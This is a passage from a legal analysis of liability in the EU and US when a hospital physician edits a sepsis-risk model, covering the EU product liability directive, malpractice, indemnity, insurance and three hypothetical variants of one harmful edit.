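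A vendor that supplies an editing interface and tells physicians how to use it has probably authorised edits within the documented range. But a manufacturer does not consent to someone else's component merely by making it technically possible to connect one. The German government's bill to implement the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), applies the same idea of consent to modifications. So a vendor has not necessarily agreed to any edit just because its model file opens in GAM Changer. The hard cases lie in between, such as an interface that allows any setting but comes with a manual advising caution.

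Under the directive's definition, a manufacturer also has control of a product if it can supply software updates, as most vendors can. Read literally, this means that much medical software never leaves the vendor's control, so a hospital that edited it without permission would not become the manufacturer. The German bill avoids this problem because its test is only whether the manufacturer agreed to the change. Countries that copy the directive's wording leave the problem to their courts.

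An unauthorised edit does not excuse faults that were in the model from the start. The boy died after the original dip kept his risk below the threshold, so the vendor could face a claim over his death if the dip made the model defective. If a vendor knows that hospitals are bypassing its limits, claimants may also argue that it should have released a safety update.

If the vendor and the hospital are both liable, the family can claim the full amount from either. A doctor's mistake does not reduce what the vendor owes the family, and no contract between the vendor and the hospital can limit it.

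### Evidence and presumptions

The family must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. They cannot see the model, so the directive helps them obtain evidence. Once they have made a plausible case, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. For an edit, the old and new curves with a list of lost alerts would be far more useful than a file of weights.

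The court must also presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them.

| What the family shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | The product was defective |
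| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two was too difficult to prove |

The family does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult.

These presumptions could decide the girl's case. The earlier estimate put the chance that the edit caused her death at about 14 percent, so her parents would struggle to show that a causal link is likely. But if they prove that the edited score was defective, they can argue that a death from untreated sepsis is typical of a defect that suppresses alerts. The court would then presume the link. The hospital might cite the 14 percent estimate to rebut it, but national courts may differ on whether that is enough.

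The family has three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market or went into service, or 25 years for injuries slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. A hospital that deletes its logs after the six months the AI Act requires could therefore lack the evidence it needs in court.

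### National laws and the deadline

Each member state must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) counted three countries that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law, published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had consulted on a draft, but as of 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament.

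A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so patients in countries that are late in writing it into national law may have to sue vendors under older law. In *Marshall* (1986), however, the EU's Court of Justice let a dietitian rely on a directive against the public health authority that employed her. If a court applied the same reasoning here, a patient could use the new rules against a public hospital that edited a model, but not against the company that sold it.

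National laws may also differ where the directive aims for uniformity. Lanphear and colleagues report that the Finnish and Swedish proposals drop the word "excessive" from the test for difficulties of proof, which could make it easier for patients to benefit from the presumption. Finland also denies manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

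The directive leaves claims based on carelessness to national law. The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while the centre-right opposed more regulation. For now, a claim that a physician edited a model carelessly will depend on the country's law.

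### Malpractice, hospital negligence and product liability in the US

American liability law varies by state, but the girl's parents would generally have three kinds of claim to consider.

*Malpractice* is a professional's failure to provide the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have provided. The parents would have to show that a competent doctor would have treated their daughter even without an alert. The edit does not lower this standard, but it can affect what the doctor should have known. If the hospital had warned staff that the new curve lowered scores between 101 and 103°F, the doctor would find it harder to justify relying on the absence of an alert.

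The physician who edited the model had never met the girl, and malpractice usually requires a relationship between doctor and patient. Minnesota's highest court took a broader view in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019). A nurse practitioner had phoned a hospital doctor about admitting a woman, he advised against it, and the woman died of sepsis days later. The court held that he could owe the patient a duty of care because he could foresee that the nurse practitioner would rely on his advice. A physician who edits a model can also foresee that colleagues will rely on its score. But her edit affects thousands of patients she doesn't know, while the hospital doctor had discussed a particular patient's case, and other courts may not extend the duty that far.

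*Hospital negligence* covers both the carelessness of employees and the hospital's own failures, such as poor procedures or unsafe equipment. Many American doctors are independent contractors, which can make it harder to hold a hospital responsible for their mistakes. An edit to a shared model gives the parents another basis for a claim, because the hospital itself decided to use the new version. They would ask who tested and approved it, and the hospital's defense would be weak if it couldn't answer.

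*Product liability* applies to those who make or sell a product with a defective design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warnings. Courts have not settled whether software is a product. They also tend to treat hospitals as service providers, so a hospital that edits a model for its own patients may not face a product liability claim. The vendor may, but strict liability traditionally requires that the product reached the user without substantial change, and the vendor could argue that the edit was such a change.

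For most of these claims, the parents must show that the defendant's mistake more likely than not caused the death, and a probability of 14 percent is far too low. In malpractice cases, some states instead allow compensation for a lost chance of survival. If the full damages were $1 million and the court awarded a share equal to the lost chance, the parents would receive about $140,000.

No well-known court decision concerns a model whose weights a customer edited. The closest guides may be cases about altered machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker was injured when his hand went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for its customer's alteration. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a supermarket had removed the safety guard from a meat grinder. The same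 court held that a manufacturer can still have a duty to warn users about such a danger, even if it isn't liable for the design. By analogy, a vendor might avoid liability for an unauthorised edit but still have to warn customers about edits it knows they make.

### California's AB 316 and the federal AI LEAD Act

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in defence that the system acted autonomously. A hospital could not escape liability by arguing that an AI system chose the harmful weights itself, and neither could an editor who let GPT-6 Astra rewrite a neural network. The law does not itself make the editor liable, and she could still dispute that the edit caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it or point to the fault of others. It changes little for additive models,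 since nobody would claim that a temperature curve acts on its own.

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would go further by creating a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. A deployer that made a substantial modification would be liable as a developer. The bill defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change that alters the system's purpose, use, function or design and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated.

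The bill exempts changes that only reduce risk, but this would protect few edits, because most reduce one risk and increase another. The developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by the deployer's modification. Unlike the EU directive, the bill covers financial harm, so it could help a loan applicant wrongly rejected by an edited model.

Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2937* lists no action on the AI LEAD Act after its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August, lists only one enacted law, which concerns intimate images published without consent. The AI LEAD Act will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

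### Who pays in the end

A physician who edits a model as part of her job will rarely bear the full cost of a mistake. The hospital that employs her is usually liable for her work, and under the EU directive it is more likely than she is to count as the manufacturer, because it puts the edited model into use. Employment law then limits what the hospital can recover from her. German courts generally make employees pay nothing for slight negligence, part of the damage for ordinary negligence, and often all of it for gross negligence. California requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs.

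These protections weaken if the editor acts outside her job or deliberately causes harm. A physician who bypasses the approval process, or a credit officer who edits a model to raise his bonus, may have to pay damages personally. The hospital should therefore state in writing who may edit the model and under what conditions. Otherwise, a physician may learn only after an accident that her employer considers the edit outside her job.

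The vendor and the hospital can divide the cost in an *indemnity clause*, one party's promise to cover certain losses of the other. A sensible clause would make the vendor pay for harm from edits within the range it tested, and the hospital pay for harm from edits outside that range. If a German court ordered the hospital to pay €600,000 and the contract assigned half to the vendor, the hospital could recover €300,000. The family would get the full sum from the hospital even if the vendor were bankrupt.

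A broad clause can shift costs to a party with little influence over the edit. A vendor might make the hospital cover every claim that arises after an edit, including claims about faults the vendor put in the model. The AI LEAD Act would make terms in a developer's contract with a deployer unenforceable if they unreasonably limit the developer's liability. The EU directive lets a larger vendor agree in advance not to recover compensation from a small software firm that supplies the editing tool for the vendor's product.

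Insurance may not cover edits either. A physician's malpractice policy covers medical care, and the insurer could argue that changing a model is software development. The hospital's policy may be written for a care provider, not a manufacturer. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises companies to check their product liability, cyber and technology policies against the new rules, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release for German insurance brokers, warns of gaps in existing business policies. Before allowing the first edit, a hospital should ask its insurers to confirm in writing that they cover edits, including any liability as a manufacturer.

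### One sepsis edit under three variants

Suppose a vendor sells a hospital the sepsis model in 2027, and a physician makes the averaging edit, which lowers the girl's temperature score from 0.70 to 0.60 and removes her alert. For the EU column, suppose also that the hospital is in Germany and that the final law follows the government's bill.

| Variant | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| The physician used the vendor's interface as intended | The vendor is liable if the edited model is defective, and the hospital if it was careless | The vendor may face design and warning claims, and the hospital a negligence claim |
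| The edit went beyond the permitted range | The hospital is probably liable as the manufacturer | The vendor has a strong defence, and the negligence claim against the hospital is stronger |
| Nobody kept a record | The vendor and the hospital may both struggle to prove their defences | The parents may struggle to prove that the edit caused the death |

In the first variant, the vendor's interface lets hospitals move any score by up to 0.15, and the largest change in this edit is 0.12. The vendor agreed to such edits, so under the German bill the hospital does not become the manufacturer, and the vendor cannot use the defense that the defect arose after the sale. The vendor can still argue that the edited model is not defective, since no score catches every case. The hospital could be liable under ordinary German law if it never checked which children would lose their alerts. In the US,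 the parents could argue that the interface should have warned the physician that averaging would lower some scores. The vendor would reply that a physician can see this on the curve.

In the second variant, the vendor allows changes of at most 0.05, but the physician exports the model and edits it with another tool. A change within that limit would have kept the girl's score at 0.65 or higher and her risk at 15.1 percent or more, above the 15 percent alert threshold. In Germany, the hospital would probably be liable as the manufacturer even if the physician had tested the edit carefully. The hospital could not blame an unmodified part, because the edited curve removed the alert. The parents would still need to establish that the missing alert caused the death, if necessary with the help of a presumption.

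An American court would probably treat the vendor's limit as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done. If the AI LEAD Act were in force, the parents could also try to hold the hospital liable as a developer. The hospital could not rely on the exception for changes that only reduce risk, because the edit made alerts less likely for some children. The vendor would have a weaker defense if it knew other customers routinely bypassed the limit and had not warned them.

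In the third variant, the hospital knows that someone changed the curve, but not when, with which tool or with whose permission. The German court could not order the hospital to hand over a record that never existed, so the missing record does not automatically create a presumption of defect. The parents could argue that proof is excessively difficult, but they would still have to show that a defect or a causal link was likely. If they could, the missing record would make it hard for the vendor to prove that the defect arose after the sale and without its consent, and would leave the hospital with little evidence to rebut a presumption.

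American courts sometimes tell a jury that it may assume lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it. They usually do this only if the party had a duty to preserve the evidence, so the instruction may not help the parents if nobody ever made a record. The parents could still present the missing record as a sign of carelessness, but they would also have to show that the edit affected their daughter.

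Comparing the hospital's current model with the vendor's original would show the size of the edit, but not when the edited model went into use. If it went into use the day after the girl's visit, the edit cannot have harmed her, but the hospital may be unable to prove this without a dated record.
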